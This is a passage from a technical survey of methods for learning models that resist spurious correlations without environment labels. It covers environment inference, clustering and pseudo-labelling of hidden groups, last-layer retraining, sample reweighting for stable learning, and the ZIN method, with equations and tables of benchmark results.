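EDNIL almost matched IRM on the two simpler datasets, but closed only about half of the gap between ERM and IRM on Waterbirds and SNLI. The Waterbirds scores aren't comparable with those in other studies, because Huang and colleagues merged the original training and validation sets, and the validation set has many more minority examples. EDNIL needed no group labels for tuning, because its settings were chosen by accuracy on the worst *inferred* environment of the validation data.

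On Adult-Confounded, removing the label-independence loss cut EDNIL's accuracy to 41.3%, about the same as ERM. Without the feedback from the invariant model, accuracy was 72.5%, so most of EDNIL's advantage over ERM there doesn't depend on that feedback. The feedback might do harm early on. If the supposedly invariant model still relies on colour, a split that exposes colour gives it very different losses in the two environments, and EDNIL penalizes that split.

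EDNIL needs much less computation than KerHRM. A run on a single graphics card took 2 minutes on Coloured MNIST, 40 on Waterbirds and 60 on SNLI. But EDNIL has several extra settings, including the number of heads, τ and the weights of the losses, although surplus heads did little harm on Coloured MNIST. It also assumes that the label is equally common in every environment, which is often false for real sources such as hospitals.

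Huang and colleagues describe EDNIL as less sensitive to its starting model than EIIL, and their experiments support this. In training, they varied how often colour disagreed with the label from 10% to 30%, while shape disagreed 20% of the time. EDNIL's results stayed fairly close to IRM's throughout, even where colour was the weaker predictor and EIIL failed. But they never tested EDNIL on data like MCOLOR, where it would probably discard the true cause.

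### When each example is a whole trajectory

Alternation is on firmer ground when each example contains many observations. Liu, He and colleagues (2025), in *Environment Inference for Learning Generalizable Dynamical System*, apply it to systems that change over time, such as populations of predators and prey. Each example is a trajectory, and trajectories from different environments follow the same kind of equation with different parameters. Their method, DynaInfer, models the dynamics as

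$$\frac{dx_t}{dt} = h(x_t;\, \theta, \phi_e),$$

where θ is common to all environments and φₑ is specific to environment e. DynaInfer assigns each trajectory to the environment whose current model predicts it best, retrains all the models on the new assignment, and repeats. This is the logic of k-means clustering, with models in place of cluster centres. Unlike HRM, DynaInfer doesn't try to discard what varies. It keeps φₑ and uses it for prediction, after identifying the environment of a new trajectory from its opening stretch.

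Both steps of DynaInfer minimize the same loss, so the loss never rises from one round to the next. Under mild conditions, every decrease also exceeds some fixed amount, so the loss must stop falling after finitely many rounds. HRM lacks this guarantee, but DynaInfer may still stop at a local optimum, where neither step lowers the loss even though a better assignment exists.

The table gives test errors when DynaInfer supplies the environments for LEADS, an existing method that normally needs environment labels.

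| Mean squared error | One environment for all | One per trajectory | DynaInfer | True labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predators and prey | 0.0741 | 0.00049 | 0.00008 | 0.00007 |
| Chemical reaction | 0.0096 | 0.00165 | 0.00004 | 0.00013 |
| Fluid flow | 0.0671 | 0.0411 | 0.0071 | 0.0066 |

DynaInfer did almost as well as using the true labels on two systems and better on the third. But when combined with CoDA, another existing method, its error on the predator–prey system was about six times the error with true labels and varied a lot between runs. Liu and colleagues also found that assuming too many environments did little harm, while assuming too few made the results worse.

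The task is probably easier than HRM's because a trajectory contains much more evidence about its environment than a single labelled image does. Every environment of Coloured MNIST includes both digits whose colour matches their label and digits whose colour doesn't, whereas a whole trajectory can fit one set of parameters well and every other set badly.

A forecasting method gets a similar benefit by combining the environment assignments of neighbouring observations. *Time-Series Forecasting for Out-of-Distribution Generalization Using Invariant Learning* (2024) also assigns each example to the environment whose model has the lowest loss, but then takes a majority vote among examples close to it in time. For example, a single assignment to environment 2 in a run of 1s becomes a 1. This helps if environments persist over time, but it needs the order of the observations, which ordinary pooled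 data don't include.

### Splitting during training, and learned transformations

ProME splits the data once, partway through training, which places it between a fixed partition and full alternation. Wang and colleagues argue that a partition from a separate model reflects that model's features, which may not match those the final network learns. A variant, ProME-Refresh, updates the split as training continues.

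*Universal Adaptive Environment Discovery* creates environments by transforming the examples rather than dividing them up. For instance, it rotates digits or changes how often colour matches the label. It alternates between updating a probability distribution over these transformations and updating the model. Its version of IRM reached 72.3% on Coloured MNIST, compared with 66.8% for IRM with the original environments. Ordinary IRM did about as well (72.2%) with two hand-picked environments in which colour disagrees with the label 20% and 80% of the time.

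It is less clear that *learning* the distribution helps. In the printed objective, the distribution minimizes the same loss as the model, so it should drift towards easy environments unless something constrains it. Consistent with this, in an experiment without the term that keeps the distribution near its starting point, the average rate at which colour disagreed with the label fell from 35% to 20%, and accuracy dropped to 67.5%. On Waterbirds, using the smaller of two networks, the GroupDRO version had the same worst-group accuracy (78.0%) with and without the learned distribution.

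The method also needs someone to specify the possible transformations by hand. Someone who includes a transformation that varies the link between colour and label has already identified colour as the unreliable feature.

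## Can clustering, or a few labelled examples, recover the hidden groups?

Clustering usually recovers hidden groups only roughly, but a small set of labelled examples can be enough to match GroupDRO trained with full group labels. Both approaches give every training example a *pseudo-label*, a guess at its group, and then train as if the guesses were correct. The first gets its guesses by clustering the representations of a trained network. The second labels the spurious attribute, such as the background, for a few examples and trains a model to predict it for the rest.

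Unlike clustering, the few labels also add information to the pooled data, so the impossibility theorem of Lin and colleagues doesn't apply.

### GEORGE: clustering within each class

Sohoni, Dunnmon and colleagues (2020), in *No Subclass Left Behind*, start from the observation that a class often contains distinct subclasses that nobody has labelled. Their method, GEORGE, has five steps:

1. Train a network with ERM on the class labels.
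2. Take each example's activations in the second-to-last layer and reduce them to one or two numbers.
3. Within each class, fit between 2 and 10 Gaussian clusters. Keep the number with the best *silhouette score*, which is high when points lie much closer to their own cluster than to the next one.
4. If the representation has two dimensions, split each cluster into five and keep any piece that scores better than before, because the first pass often misses small groups.
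5. Train a new network with GroupDRO, using the clusters as groups, and keep the version that does best on the worst cluster of the validation data.

HRM clusters examples by the rule that links features to the label, whereas GEORGE clusters their representations. GEORGE needs no group labels at any stage.

The table shows how well the best-matching cluster captured a hidden group, and the resulting worst-group accuracy. *Precision* is the share of the cluster that belongs to the group, and *recall* is the share of the group that falls in the cluster. U-MNIST is MNIST with 95% of the 8s removed, and the task is to tell digits below 5 from the rest.

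| Hidden group | Share of its class | Precision | Recall | ERM | GEORGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds on land | 5% | 19% | 91% | 63.3 | 76.2 |
| Digit 8 (U-MNIST) | 1.2% | 54% | 74% | 93.9 | 95.7 |
| Blond men (CelebA) | 6% | 14% | 88% | 40.3 | 53.7 |
| Blond men, pretrained features | 6% | 93% | 68% | 40.3 | 87.3 |

The third row is poor compared with the 89.3% that GroupDRO reached on CelebA with true labels. A precision of 14% means that the "blond men" cluster also contained about a third of the blond women. In the last row, Sohoni and colleagues clustered features from BiT, an image network pretrained on a very large collection of pictures, and nearly matched GroupDRO with true labels.

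### When do hidden groups separate?

A network's prediction depends only on its features, so two groups with identical features must have identical accuracy. If a model gets 95% of one group right and 40% of another, the two groups' features must differ. The groups on which a model does much worse can therefore always be separated from the rest to some degree.

But they don't necessarily form neat clusters. For Waterbirds and the weaker CelebA result, the automatic procedure reduced each representation to a single number, a measure of how strongly the network favours the right or wrong class. Clustering on that number mostly picks out the examples the network gets wrong or nearly wrong, so here GEORGE works much like the error-splitting methods described earlier. When a group makes up only 6% of its class, even a modest error rate in the rest of the class produces enough errors to outnumber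 the group.

The choice of features matters a lot, and the silhouette score is an unreliable way to make it. On CelebA, BiT features gave better results than the ERM features but had a lower score, so GEORGE would not have selected them. They gave worse results on the other datasets, and on U-MNIST they never separated out the 8s. The number of clusters matters less. On U-MNIST, worst-group accuracy was 95.0% with two clusters per class, 96.3% with five and 90.8% with a hundred.

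Clusters can also reveal groups that nobody was looking for. In the ISIC collection of skin-lesion photographs, 48% of the benign images show a brightly coloured patch, which makes them easy to classify. GEORGE separated images with and without patches almost perfectly. In 70% of runs it also found a cluster made up mostly of lesions that had needed a biopsy. But training GroupDRO on these clusters didn't improve results on the hard images, and neither did training it on the true patch labels. The lesions in those images may be harder to tell from malignant ones, in which case better group labels can't help.

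### Spreading a few labels

*Spread Spurious Attribute* (SSA; Nam, Kim and colleagues, 2022) starts with a small set of examples whose spurious attribute is known and trains a network to predict that attribute. The network trains on the known labels where they exist. For an unlabelled example, it uses its own prediction as the label whenever its confidence exceeds a threshold.

With one threshold for all groups, the network soon becomes confident about the common groups and learns mostly from them. SSA therefore fixes the threshold only for the rarest group, counts how many examples pass, and sets the other thresholds so that each group contributes a similar number. In one CelebA run, a single threshold admitted 45,897 non-blond women and 712 blond men, while separate thresholds admitted 501 non-blond women and 716 blond men.

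SSA then gives every training example a pseudo-label, runs GroupDRO and uses the labelled examples again to tune it. The table compares SSA with JTT, which uses the labelled examples only for tuning.

| Share of validation labels used | Waterbirds: labels | SSA | JTT | CelebA: labels | SSA | JTT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1,199 | 89.0 | 86.7 | 19,867 | 89.8 | 81.1 |
| 20% | 240 | 88.9 | 84.0 | 3,973 | 88.9 | 81.1 |
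| 10% | 120 | 88.9 | 86.9 | 1,987 | 90.0 | 81.1 |
| 5% | 60 | 87.1 | 76.0 | 993 | 86.7 | 82.2 |

GroupDRO with group labels for all the training data reached 89.2% on Waterbirds and 88.5% on CelebA in the same study. SSA matched it with a tenth of the validation labels. On Waterbirds that meant training the attribute predictor on 58 images, six of them from the worst group. Using validation images helped, because waterbirds on land make up 11% of the validation set but only 1.2% of the training set. A random sample of 120 training images would contain one or two on average.

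### How wrong pseudo-labels affect GroupDRO

The CelebA results with 993 labels show how much error GroupDRO can tolerate. The attribute predictor classified 75.7% of blond men as men and 92.7% of blond women as women. The training data contain 1,387 blond men and 22,880 blond women, so these rates imply that the pseudo-group "blond men" contained more women than men.

Suppose that a hair-colour classifier gets half of the blond men wrong but only 5% of the blond women, regardless of their pseudo-labels. GroupDRO would then measure these error rates:

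| Pseudo-group | Men | Women | Measured error |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Blond men" | 1,050 | 1,670 | 22% |
| "Blond women" | 337 | 21,210 | 6% |

GroupDRO still gives the most weight to the right group, but that group's error rate appears less than half as high as it is. If another group had an error rate of 25%, GroupDRO would prioritise that group first.

The guarantee also becomes much weaker. Suppose training reduces the first pseudo-group's error to 10%. Those errors could all be on men, and the hair classifier could also get all 337 men in the other pseudo-group wrong, which would add only 1.6 points to that group's measured error. In that worst case, the true error on blond men would be 44%. SSA did far better in practice, with an error of at most about 13% on any group. One possible reason is that men whom the predictor misclassifies as women also have fewer features that mislead the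 hair classifier.

Sohoni and colleagues prove a general bound on this effect. Let ε be the largest error in the estimated distribution of any class or group (measured by total variation distance), M the largest possible loss, and π the estimated share of the smallest group. The estimated loss of each group is then off by at most

$$\frac{3M\varepsilon}{\pi},$$

plus a term that shrinks as the dataset grows. Blond men are 0.85% of the CelebA training data, so the bound multiplies ε by about 350. It says nothing useful unless the groups are estimated almost perfectly, but it shows why errors are most dangerous for rare groups.

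At the other extreme, pseudo-labels assigned at random within each class give every pseudo-group the same mix of examples, so GroupDRO can do little more than balance the classes. In *Learning Fair Classifiers with Partially Annotated Group Labels*, Jung, Chun and Moon (2021) make use of this effect. They also train a group classifier on the labelled examples, but when it isn't confident about an example, they draw that example's group at random, in the proportions found in its class. They prove that this amounts to leaving the example out of the fairness constraint, though its class label can still be used for training.

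The test used UTKFace, a set of about 20,000 face photographs, where the task is to predict one of three age bands and the groups are four ethnicities. Results were measured by the largest accuracy gap between groups within an age band, so they aren't comparable with worst-group accuracies. With group labels for 10% of the training data, a fairness method called MFD left a gap of 35.8 points when it used every pseudo-label, and 27.3 points when random labels replaced the uncertain ones. With group labels for all the training data, the gap was 24.0 points.

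The random labels *lowered* the accuracy of the pseudo-labels, from 77.7% to 75.2%. Wrong pseudo-labels that look confident seem to do more harm than random ones. But random labels don't always help. On CelebA, they barely changed MFD's results with 1% of the labels, and with another fairness method, FairHSIC, they widened the gap at three of the four label shares tested.

### Spending the labels on the last layer

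You can also skip pseudo-labels and use the labelled examples to retrain a small part of the network. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2022) found that ERM networks often learn the right features but give them too little weight. An ERM model trained on Waterbirds had a worst-group accuracy of 73.8%. On images with plain grey backgrounds, the same model reached 93.7%, close to the 95.5% of a model trained on grey backgrounds.

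*Deep feature reweighting* (DFR) freezes an ERM network and replaces its last layer with a new one fitted on group-balanced data. For Waterbirds, the balanced data consist of all 133 validation images of waterbirds on land and 133 images drawn at random from each of the other three groups. DFR makes ten such draws, fits a layer on each and averages the layers.

| Worst-group accuracy (%) | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments |
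|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled validation examples | 1,199 | 19,867 | 82,462 | 45,180 |
| SSA with 5% of them | 87.1 | 86.7 | 76.5 | 69.5 |
| SSA with all of them | 89.0 | 89.8 | 76.6 | 69.9 |
| DFR with all of them | 92.9 | 88.3 | 74.7 | 70.1 |
| GroupDRO with training labels too | 91.4 | 88.9 | 77.7 | 69.9 |

DFR and SSA perform about equally well with the same labels, and each does better on two datasets. DFR needs much less compute, because it fits only one linear layer and has one setting to tune. SSA may be the better choice when labelled minority examples are very scarce, since it can find more of them in the training data.

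Retraining more of the network doesn't help. Training all layers from scratch on the balanced validation data gave 35.6% on Waterbirds, because a few hundred images are too few for a network to learn to recognize birds. For the same reason, DFR depends on good features from the earlier training. Without pretraining on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, it reached only 53.9% on Waterbirds, but 85.0% on CelebA. Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky (2024), in *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations*, point out that a network can discard useful information before the last layer, so they retrain on features selected from all layers. They report significant improvements on several benchmarks.

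### Retraining without group labels

LaBonte, Muthukumar and Kumar (2023), in *Towards Last-layer Retraining for Group Robustness with Fewer Annotations*, asked how much of DFR's success depends on group labels. They retrained the last layer on half of the validation data, balancing only the classes. They also developed SELF, which picks the examples on which the ERM model disagrees most with an earlier checkpoint of itself. It needs only the class labels of those examples, sometimes as few as 20, and fine-tunes the last layer on them.

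| Worst-group accuracy (%) | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class-balanced ERM | 81.9 | 67.2 | 69.2 | 61.4 |
| Class-balanced retraining | 92.6 | 73.7 | 64.7 | 80.4 |
| SELF, random examples | 91.1 | 80.2 | 65.0 | 80.5 |
| SELF, disagreements | 93.0 | 83.9 | 70.7 | 79.1 |
| DFR with group labels | 92.4 | 87.0 | 70.8 | 81.8 |

(These CivilComments scores use four groups instead of the usual sixteen, so they look higher than in other studies.)

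The Waterbirds column provides little evidence about whether group labels matter, because half of the validation images in each class have land backgrounds and half have water, so balancing the classes also balances the groups. CelebA is a fairer test, and class balancing alone falls 13 points short of DFR on it. Disagreements recover most of that difference, but random examples already recover about half of it.

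One advantage of disagreement over counting errors is that it doesn't matter which of the two models is more biased. On CivilComments, worst-group accuracy fell during ERM training, contrary to what JTT assumes, and a version of SELF that selected the ERM model's mistakes scored only 62.7%. All versions of SELF still used group labels to choose their settings.

LaBonte and colleagues also held back 5% of the ordinary training data for class-balanced retraining, and used no group labels, even for tuning. This beat class-balanced ERM trained on all the data by up to 17 points, but did worse on MultiNLI. They could not explain the improvement, since the held-back data are as unbalanced as the rest.

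### Can a large model name the attribute?

A vision-language model such as CLIP can replace some of the labelling. It maps images and texts into the same space, so it can label an image's background by checking whether the image lies closer to a description of land or of water. *Debiased Prompt Tuning in Vision-Language Model without Annotations* (2025) uses text descriptions this way to produce pseudo-groups. This avoids labelling each image by hand, but someone still has to know which attribute to describe.

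Language models can suggest candidate spurious attributes. For *Black Sheep in the Herd* (2025), the researchers consulted ChatGPT and Wikipedia, and looked at five random training images per category with heatmaps of the regions that influenced the model. They then sorted the attributes by hand into those of the object and those of its surroundings, and counted the latter as spurious.

Long lists of candidates are hard to use with GroupDRO. *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias* (2026) points out that the number of groups is the number of classes multiplied by the number of values of each spurious attribute. Two classes and ten yes-or-no attributes make 2,048 groups. The 4,795 training images of Waterbirds would then average about two per group, far too few for GroupDRO to estimate each group's loss.

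## Can reweighting the training examples do without environments?

Reweighting can do without environments, but only against one kind of shift. *Stable learning* methods weight the training examples so that the input features become statistically independent of one another, then train on the weighted data. They neither need nor infer environment labels. They assume *covariate shift*, in which the mix of inputs may change between environments but the probability of the label given all the inputs stays the same. Coloured MNIST violates this assumption, and the weights don't help there.

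### Why a wrong model uses spurious features

Suppose there are three inputs, A, B and C, each +1 or −1 with equal probability. The label is A + AB, so A matters only when B is +1. C has no influence on the label, but in the training data it equals the product AB 90% of the time. A linear model has no term for the product, so the best linear fit substitutes C and predicts A + 0.8C. Its mean squared error is 0.36. If C equals AB only 10% of the time in a new environment, the error rises to 2.92. A model that predicts A alone has an error of 1 in both environments.

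A model with a product term would not use C and would make no errors anywhere. With unlimited data, C is a problem only because the linear model is *misspecified*, meaning it can't represent the true relation.

*Stable Learning via Sample Reweighting* (Shen, Cui and colleagues, 2019) showed that when inputs are correlated, a small misspecification can cause large errors in the fitted slopes. If the linear form is wrong by at most δ at any point, the slopes can be off by as much as δ/γ, where γ² is the smallest eigenvalue of the inputs' covariance matrix. For two standardized inputs with a correlation of 0.99, γ is 0.1, so the slopes can be off by ten times δ however much data you have. If the inputs are uncorrelated, γ is 1 and the slopes can be off by at most δ.

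The remedy is to weight the examples so that the correlations disappear. The ideal weights and the regression that uses them are

$$w(x) = \frac{P(x_1)\,P(x_2)\cdots P(x_d)}{P(x_1, x_2, \ldots, x_d)}, \qquad \hat\beta = \arg\min_\beta \sum_{i=1}^{n} w(x_i)\,(y_i - \beta^\top x_i)^2.$$

In the example, rows where C equals AB get a weight of 0.5/0.9 ≈ 0.56, and the other rows get 0.5/0.1 = 5. In the weighted data, C equals AB half the time, and the regression predicts A alone. The training error rises from 0.36 to 1, but the model does equally well when C changes.

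### Two ways to find the weights

The formula needs the probability of every combination of inputs, and twenty yes-or-no inputs already have more than a million combinations. Kuang, Xiong and colleagues (2018), in *Stable Prediction across Unknown Environments*, avoided estimating these probabilities by borrowing a technique from causal inference. They treat each yes-or-no feature in turn as if it were a medical treatment, and look for weights that make the "treated" and "untreated" examples alike in all other features:

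$$\min_{W} \sum_{j} \big\| \bar x_{-j}^{\,W}(x_j = 1) - \bar x_{-j}^{\,W}(x_j = 0) \big\|^2.$$

Here each x̄ is the weighted average of the other features among examples with the given value of feature j. With unlimited data, weights of 1/P(x) bring this sum to zero if every combination of features can occur. That is a strong requirement with many features, so the full method also compresses the inputs with an autoencoder (a network that learns to reconstruct its input from a smaller representation).

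Kuang, Xiong and colleagues (2020), in *Stable Prediction with Model Misspecification and Agnostic Distribution Shift*, extended the idea to numerical inputs. Their method, decorrelated weighting regression (DWR), minimizes the squared weighted covariances of all pairs of inputs,

$$\min_W \sum_{j \neq k} \operatorname{Cov}_W(X_j, X_k)^2,$$

while limiting how much the weights vary. They tested it with the kind of biased selection that HRM's simulations later used, training in one environment and testing in many. With 2,000 examples and ten inputs, DWR reduced the average error only from 0.514 to 0.473, compared with ordinary regression. But the standard deviation of the error across environments fell from 0.090 to 0.012. DWR did worse than ordinary regression where the spurious correlation was about as strong as in training, since it had given up a useful predictor.

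They found the same trade-off when they predicted air pollution from the weather in ten US states, with training data from one state. DWR predicted less accurately than the other methods in states with weather similar to the training state's, and more accurately in the states where the weather differed most. However, they chose DWR's settings using data from four states, so this test used some information about environments.

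Balancing pairs of inputs isn't always enough. In the A, B and C example, every pair is already independent, so the balancing terms are zero and C keeps its coefficient of 0.8. Kuang and colleagues point out that you can add products or powers of the inputs to the objective, but you have to decide which ones.

Shen and colleagues' method, the sample reweighted decorrelation operator (SRDO), can find such dependences by itself:

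1. Make a copy of the data in which each column is drawn at random from the original column, independently of the others. Each input keeps its own distribution but loses its relation to the rest.
2. Train a classifier to tell rows of the shuffled copy from real rows.
3. Give each real row x the weight P(shuffled | x) / P(real | x), and divide all weights by their average.

In the example, rows where C equals AB make up 90% of the real data and 50% of the shuffled copy. A perfect classifier gives these rows odds of 0.5 to 0.9 of coming from the shuffled copy, which is the correct weight for them. The method can remove any dependence that the classifier can detect.

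Shen and colleagues tested SRDO on ten inputs arranged in correlated pairs. The gain depended on the strength of the correlation and the amount of data. With 1,000 examples and a correlation of 0.5, SRDO's average error was 1.141, against 1.173 for ordinary regression. With a correlation of 0.9, it was 1.225 against 1.476. But with the same correlation and only 500 examples, SRDO did no better than ordinary regression (1.385 against 1.382). They also trained models to predict real house prices, using houses built from 1900 to 1919. SRDO did about as well as the other methods on houses from the first two periods (roughly four decades) and clearly better on newer ones.

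### StableNet: decorrelating learned features

For photographs, *Deep Stable Learning for Out-Of-Distribution Generalization* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2021) decorrelates the features that a neural network computes rather than the pixels. Its method, StableNet, alternates between training the network on the weighted examples and updating the example weights to make the network's current features less dependent on one another.

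Covariance misses many dependences between such features. If a feature takes the values −1, 0 and 1 equally often, its covariance with its own square is zero, although it determines the square completely. StableNet therefore passes each feature through several random cosine functions, called *random Fourier features*, and penalizes the covariances of the results:

$$\min_w \sum_{i<j} \big\| \widehat{\operatorname{Cov}}_w\big(u(Z_i),\, v(Z_j)\big) \big\|_F^2, \qquad u_k(z) = \sqrt{2}\,\cos(\omega_k z + \phi_k),$$

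where Zᵢ is the i-th feature of the network, v has the same form as u, and ω and φ are random numbers. If two variables are independent, every function of one is uncorrelated with every function of the other. About five random functions per feature are enough in practice to detect most dependence.

The other difficulty is scale. A network is trained on only a small batch of images at a time, which is too few to estimate dependences across the dataset. StableNet keeps running averages of features and example weights from earlier batches and joins them to the current batch whenever it updates the example weights. On NICO, a set of photographs of objects in varied contexts, results varied much more between runs without these averages.

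Zhang and colleagues also used PACS, VLCS (photographs from four older datasets) and MNIST-M (digits on backgrounds cut from photographs). In most tests, they made one source of images dominant, since real datasets rarely contain equal amounts from each source. The table compares StableNet with an ordinary network and with DG-MMLD, which infers the sources by clustering.

| Accuracy (%) | Ordinary network | DG-MMLD | StableNet |
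|---|---|---|---|
| PACS, sources mixed 5:1:1 | 72.9 | 72.6 | 79.7 |
| VLCS, sources mixed 5:1:1 | 61.5 | 61.9 | 68.0 |
| NICO, dominant context | 51.7 | 47.2 | 59.8 |
| MNIST-M, 95% of each digit on its main background | 66.1 | 71.4 | 75.5 |
| PACS, sources of similar size | 79.9 | 81.8 | 84.7 |

The clustering method gained little or nothing when one source dominated the photographs, whereas StableNet gained 6 to 8 points. In the last row, StableNet also beat four methods that use the true source labels, which had scored 80.7% to 81.7% in their original papers. RSC, a regularization method that also works without source labels, did slightly better than StableNet in that row (85.2%).

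### What the weighted regression selects

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *A Theoretical Analysis on Independence-driven Importance Weighting for Covariate-shift Generalization*, worked out which features survive the reweighting. They define the *minimal stable variable set* as the smallest set of inputs S that predicts the average label as well as all the inputs X do:

$$\mathbb{E}[Y \mid S] = \mathbb{E}[Y \mid X].$$

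If every combination of input values has a positive probability, there is exactly one such set, S. Xu and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data and perfect weights, the weighted regression gives every input outside S a coefficient of zero, even if the true relation is nonlinear. This is because the average label depends only on the inputs in S, and in the weighted data an input outside S is independent of those inputs, so it can't be correlated with the label.

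They also state that for every input *inside* the set, some suitable weights give a nonzero coefficient. B in the example above is an exception. It belongs to the set, but its coefficient is zero under any weights that make the inputs independent with mean zero. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that the method can miss inputs like B, though they call such cases very rare.

Under covariate shift, the minimal stable variable set is also the smallest set that allows the best possible prediction in the new environment. The result covers regression with squared error and binary classification. It doesn't directly cover StableNet, which sorts images into many classes, uses features that change during training and removes dependence only between pairs of features.

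Stable learning is consistent with the impossibility theorem of Lin and colleagues. You can estimate E[Y | X] from pooled data and work out which inputs it depends on, but those inputs are the invariant features only if the relation between X and Y is the same in every environment.

### When the label causes the spurious feature

That relation changes in the case where shape agrees with the label 75% of the time and colour 85%. The two features are correlated, so stable learning reweights the examples to decorrelate them.

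| Shape points to | Colour points to | Share of the data | Weight | Label is 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 33.75% | 0.74 | 94.4% |
| 1 | 0 | 16.25% | 1.54 | 34.6% |
| 0 | 1 | 16.25% | 1.54 | 65.4% |
| 0 | 0 | 33.75% | 0.74 | 5.6% |

The weights make all four rows equally common, so shape and colour become independent. But every example in a row has the same weight, so the last column, P(Y | X), doesn't change. In the weighted data, colour still agrees with the label 79.9% of the time, and shape only 64.5%. If you code everything as +1 or −1, linear regression gives colour a coefficient of 0.60 and shape 0.29, before and after the reweighting. The predicted label follows colour in every row, so the model fails on the Coloured MNIST test set.

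The minimal stable variable set here contains both shape and colour, because colour adds information about the label even when you know the shape. This doesn't contradict the theory, which assumes covariate shift, where the probability of the label given the inputs stays the same. Here that probability changes. When shape and colour both indicate 1, the label is 1 in 94.4% of the training examples but only 25% of the test examples. Weights that depend only on the inputs can't reveal this change.

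Kuang and colleagues' methods learn the weights and the regression together, so the labels have some influence on the weights. This probably makes things worse, because lowering the weight of a badly fitted example reduces the loss, and the badly fitted examples are mostly those whose colour disagrees with the label.

The failure also depends on how noisy the labels are. Suppose no labels had been flipped, so shape always determined the label. Colour would still be an effect of the label, but it would add no information about the label once you knew the shape, so the minimal stable variable set would contain only shape. The weights would then make colour agree with the label half the time. This could help a network that learns colour first, much as giving extra weight to a biased model's errors does.

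That may be why StableNet does well on photographs. A dog in a photograph is labelled a dog whether or not there is water in the picture, so the probability of the label given the whole image hardly changes between environments. It may also explain a result in Kuang and colleagues' 2018 paper. In one experiment they deliberately broke their assumption by selecting examples whose spurious features matched the label, and their method still gave more stable predictions than logistic regression. The invariant features largely determine the label in that simulation, so the spurious ones add little information about it.

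### The cost in effective sample size

Unequal weights waste data. A common measure of the loss is the *effective sample size*,

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2},$$

which equals n when all weights are the same. If two balanced yes-or-no inputs agree with each other in a share a of the examples, making them independent leaves 4a(1 − a) of the sample. For the shape and colour data that is 88%. For inputs that agree 95% of the time it is 19%, so 1,000 examples are worth 190. If ten inputs form five separate pairs of this kind, 10,000 examples are worth between two and three.

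Much of this loss is unnecessary. Two invariant features can be strongly correlated without doing any harm, but the methods can't identify which features are invariant, so they decorrelate all features. *Stable Learning via Sparse Variable Independence* (2022) makes this criticism of DWR and SRDO, which need enormous samples as a result. Its method, SVI, alternates between reweighting and discarding inputs, but it needs the labels to learn the weights.

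*Sample Weight Averaging for Stable Prediction* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025) offers a simpler way to reduce the loss. Many different sets of weights can decorrelate the same data, and a learning algorithm finds a different set from each random starting point. Their method, SAWA, runs the algorithm ten times and averages the weights, which cancels some of the random variation between runs. They prove for versions of DWR and SRDO that an average of valid solutions is also valid.

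The table shows average errors in simulations where the invariant features have a correlation of 0.9 with one another.

| Training examples | 1,000 | 2,000 | 15,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary regression | 0.393 | 0.388 | 0.382 |
| DWR | 0.600 | 0.464 | 0.391 |
| DWR with SAWA | 0.507 | 0.407 | 0.375 |
| SRDO | 0.405 | 0.410 | 0.428 |
| SRDO with SAWA | 0.392 | 0.407 | 0.418 |
| SVI | 0.376 | 0.380 | 0.409 |
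| SVI with SAWA | 0.359 | 0.376 | 0.340 |

Averaging helped in every case, but DWR and SRDO often remained worse than ordinary regression. However, their errors varied less between environments. With 15,000 examples, for instance, the standard deviation was 0.026 for DWR with SAWA and 0.045 for ordinary regression.

The benefit was larger when the true relation was nonlinear and the model was a small neural network. With 25,000 examples and the strongest spurious correlation tested, the average error was 0.498 for ordinary training, 0.469 for SRDO and 0.201 for SRDO with SAWA. Just Train Twice reached 0.219 in the same test, so upweighting a first model's errors gave most of the same improvement. The nonlinear version of SVI did best, with an average error of 0.126 on its own and 0.121 with SAWA.

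Yu and colleagues also report that SAWA lowers the error on a version of Coloured MNIST with 25% label noise. By their description, they colour each digit according to its label and then flip some of the labels. If so, colour depends on the original label and gives no further information about the final label once the shape is known, so covariate shift holds. It does not hold in the standard benchmark, where colour depends on the flipped label.

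## What can time, place and other recorded variables add?

A date or a location can supply information that pooled inputs and labels lack, if it is linked to the changing circumstances and not directly to the label. Reweighting fails on the standard Coloured MNIST because the inputs alone don't show that colour's relation to the label changes. If every image had a date, you could check whether colour predicts the label more reliably in some months than in others. Lin and colleagues' method, ZIN ("auxiliary information Z for environmental inference"), builds this check into training.

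### How ZIN splits the data

Let Z be the auxiliary variable. ZIN learns a function ρ that takes only Z as input and gives each example a share in each of K environments. As before, Φ extracts the features. A classifier with parameters ω serves the whole dataset, and classifiers ω₁, …, ω_K each serve one environment. The objective is

$$\min_{\omega,\Phi}\;\max_{\rho,\,\omega_1,\dots,\omega_K}\; R(\omega,\Phi) + \lambda\sum_{k=1}^{K}\Big[R_{\rho^{(k)}}(\omega,\Phi) - R_{\rho^{(k)}}(\omega_k,\Phi)\Big],$$

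where R is the average loss over all examples, and R with the subscript ρ⁽ᵏ⁾ weights each example by its share in environment k. The bracket measures how much the loss falls when environment k gets its own classifier. If the shared classifier is already the best one everywhere, this is zero. Training adjusts ρ to find the split with the largest total gain, and Φ to make that gain small.

Suppose the first environment of Coloured MNIST dates from May and the second from June, and let Z be the month. The table gives the cross-entropy loss and the penalty for an ideal classifier on each set of features.

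| Features | Loss | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Shape | 0.562 | 0 |
| Colour | 0.423 | 0.0100 |
| Both | 0.354 | 0.0085 |

Shape has the lowest total once λ exceeds about 24. In the colour story, where colour is the true cause, shape would be unstable across the same months, and ZIN would keep colour. The pooled images and labels are the same in both stories, so only the dates distinguish the two.

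In practice, Lin and colleagues replace the bracket with IRM's gradient penalty and train in two stages. The first stage trains a model with ERM while ρ learns the split that raises that model's penalty most. The second stage freezes ρ and trains the model with the penalty. This is close to EIIL, except that ρ must give two examples with the same Z the same assignment, so it can't simply group a model's mistakes into one environment.

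That restriction matters when ERM relies mostly on the invariant feature, because EIIL then makes that feature look unstable. With a suitable Z, no split can do this, so ρ can raise the penalty only through what the model has learned from the spurious feature.

### Two conditions on the variable

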